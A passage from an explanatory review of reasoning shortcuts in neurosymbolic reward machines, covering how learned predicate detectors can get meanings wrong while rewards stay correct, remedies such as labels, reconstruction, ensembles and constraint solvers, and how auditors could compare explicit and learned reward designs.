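Rewards given only at the end were not very effective for learning the symbols. If the task is to visit three places in any order, a final reward shows only that the last observation was one of the three. Umili and colleagues instead gave intermediate rewards based on how far the machine was from completion. These give the detectors more information about each step, but places that play the same role in the task still earn the same rewards.

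They also wrote a program that finds every shortcut that would remain under a temporal rule even with unlimited data. With five symbols, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to map the symbols to one another. In their simpler tasks, an average of 27.3 mappings preserved the rewards, including the correct one. In the harder tasks, which also told the agent to avoid certain places, the average was 6. They call these numbers relatively low. However, the 2026 introduction, which Umili co-wrote, describes the number of shortcuts in common reinforcement-learning formulas as extremely high. If even two mappings preserve the rewards, an auditor cannot tell from the rewards which one the network has learned.

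These shortcuts did not hurt performance on the original tasks, because the network still distinguished all the events that mattered and only mixed up their names. High reward is therefore not evidence that the names are right.

Whether engineers can test the detectors separately depends on how the detectors were trained. Li and colleagues trained theirs on direct labels for each moment. These labels tie each predicate to its intended meaning, and engineers can set some aside for testing. The statistical bound that makes several small parts easy to test also assumes that someone can tell when each part is wrong. Engineers who train detectors through the machine usually do so because they lack those labels. They can check whether the final rewards are right, but this check can't detect a shortcut, in which predicates with the wrong meanings still produce the right rewards.

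A detector trained on direct labels can still be wrong. If every misleading report in the training data is long, the detector may learn to flag long reports. A tester can discover this by running the detector on labelled short reports, without knowing anything about the temporal rule.

Most of the rubric judges and vision-language detectors described so far belong to neither group, because developers simply prompt a general model with a description of the predicate. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to supply much of the needed supervision, but cite evidence that such models sometimes fail to identify basic visual concepts. Developers can test a prompted detector like any other, but if they later fine-tune it on the outcomes of whole episodes, the risk of reasoning shortcuts returns.

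### Remedies and their limits

Direct labels are the most effective remedy, but they are expensive. A flexible network may also fit the labelled combinations of predicates but misclassify others, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination. In the benchmarks that Marconato and colleagues review, direct labels prevented all shortcuts in tasks with digits and simple shapes, but not in a driving task with real images.

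An option that takes less work is to give the network a few labelled examples of each predicate and have it classify new cases by their similarity to those examples. This works if the network represents cases of the same predicate similarly. It probably does for photographs of closed drawers, but misleading reports may have little in common.

Other methods need no labels. One requires the network to reconstruct its input from the predicted symbols. A network that reads both 2 and 5 as 4 will fail, because the symbol 4 doesn't determine which digit to draw. But a network that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 will pass, because each digit still has its own symbol. Reconstruction therefore prevents a network from merging symbols but not from swapping them. Reconstruction is also hard with complex images.

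A network can also satisfy an if-then rule by never meeting its condition. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit classifier that has no labelled images of 6 and must learn them from the rule that if an image looks like a 9 upside down, it is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. Similarly, if engineers trained the office's detectors to satisfy the rule that the agent must correct misleading statements before closing, a detector could satisfy it perfectly by never reporting *misleading*. Takemura and Inoue reduced such shortcuts by tying each network output to exactly one logical statement, but they tested this on handwritten digits.

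Engineers may be able to detect a shortcut even if they cannot remove it. One method is to train five to ten networks that all predict the final outcome well, while encouraging them to disagree about the predicates. In the payment example, some networks would treat opening the invoice as approval and others would not, but all would detect the payment. The engineers would then know to collect labels for *approved*. Agreement between the networks is less informative than disagreement, because they might all have learned the same shortcut.

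Engineers can also analyse the rule before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic solver to check whether a set of constraints fixes the meaning of every symbol. If it doesn't, the solver finds the alternative meanings, and a second program adds constraints until only the intended one remains.

In one of the paper's examples, a network has four outputs that should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The constraints require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Eight assignments fit if every output stands for a different digit. Labeling the second output as 1 leaves two. (The paper gives four, which is correct only if outputs may share a digit.) Labeling the first output as 0 then leaves only the intended assignment, so two well-chosen labels are enough.

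Proponents of explicit structure hope for audits like this check, which finds a weakness before training and shows where labels would help. However, the problem is coNP-complete, so the worst cases may take impractically long for large rules. The check also tests only whether the constraints determine the meanings, not whether a particular network has learned them. It would be of little use for □¬misleading, which gives almost no information about its predicate.

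### The same audit for both designs

A fair comparison would involve planting a known fault in each kind of reward and testing whether auditors can find it, locate its cause and repair it without side effects. The result would probably depend on which fault is planted.

Suppose first that an agent can collect the same reward twice. In a reward machine, a search for counterexamples finds the problem if someone checks whether the reward can be given more than once, and the counterexample's path through the machine shows which transition is missing. After the repair, software can compare the old and new machines and confirm that rewards have changed only for trajectories that collected the reward a second time. This guarantee holds as long as the detectors stay fixed. If engineers retrain them through the new machine, the meanings of the predicates may change too.

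With a single reward model, testers can find the fault about as well by making controlled edits to the records, given the same question. But repairing it requires more training, which can alter any other score. For instance, when Wu and colleagues trained against paraphrases, accuracy on unedited chat fell somewhat.

Now suppose the reward misses misleading messages that begin with an apology. The explicit design has only a modest advantage for this fault. With either design, auditors would have to compare messages with and without apologies, and engineers would have to retrain a learned model. The separate detector narrows the search somewhat, because a wrong label on one message rules out the payment order as the cause. Retraining the detector cannot change how the machine handles payments, but it can change its labels on other messages and so affect every rule that uses the detector.

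If the fault is a missing predicate, someone reading the machine might notice the omission. Otherwise, auditors of both designs have to review whole episodes and look for rewards that seem wrong.

No published study seems to have measured all three audit tasks for both designs. Siu and colleagues measured how well people find faults in formulas, but not in learned scores. Wu and colleagues found and reduced faults in single reward models, but did not compare them with a structured alternative. Parac and Ardon diagnosed Close+Lock but did not then repair just the window detector. Nushi and colleagues came closest to measuring repairs when they corrected an image-captioning system, and some of their corrections made the captions worse.
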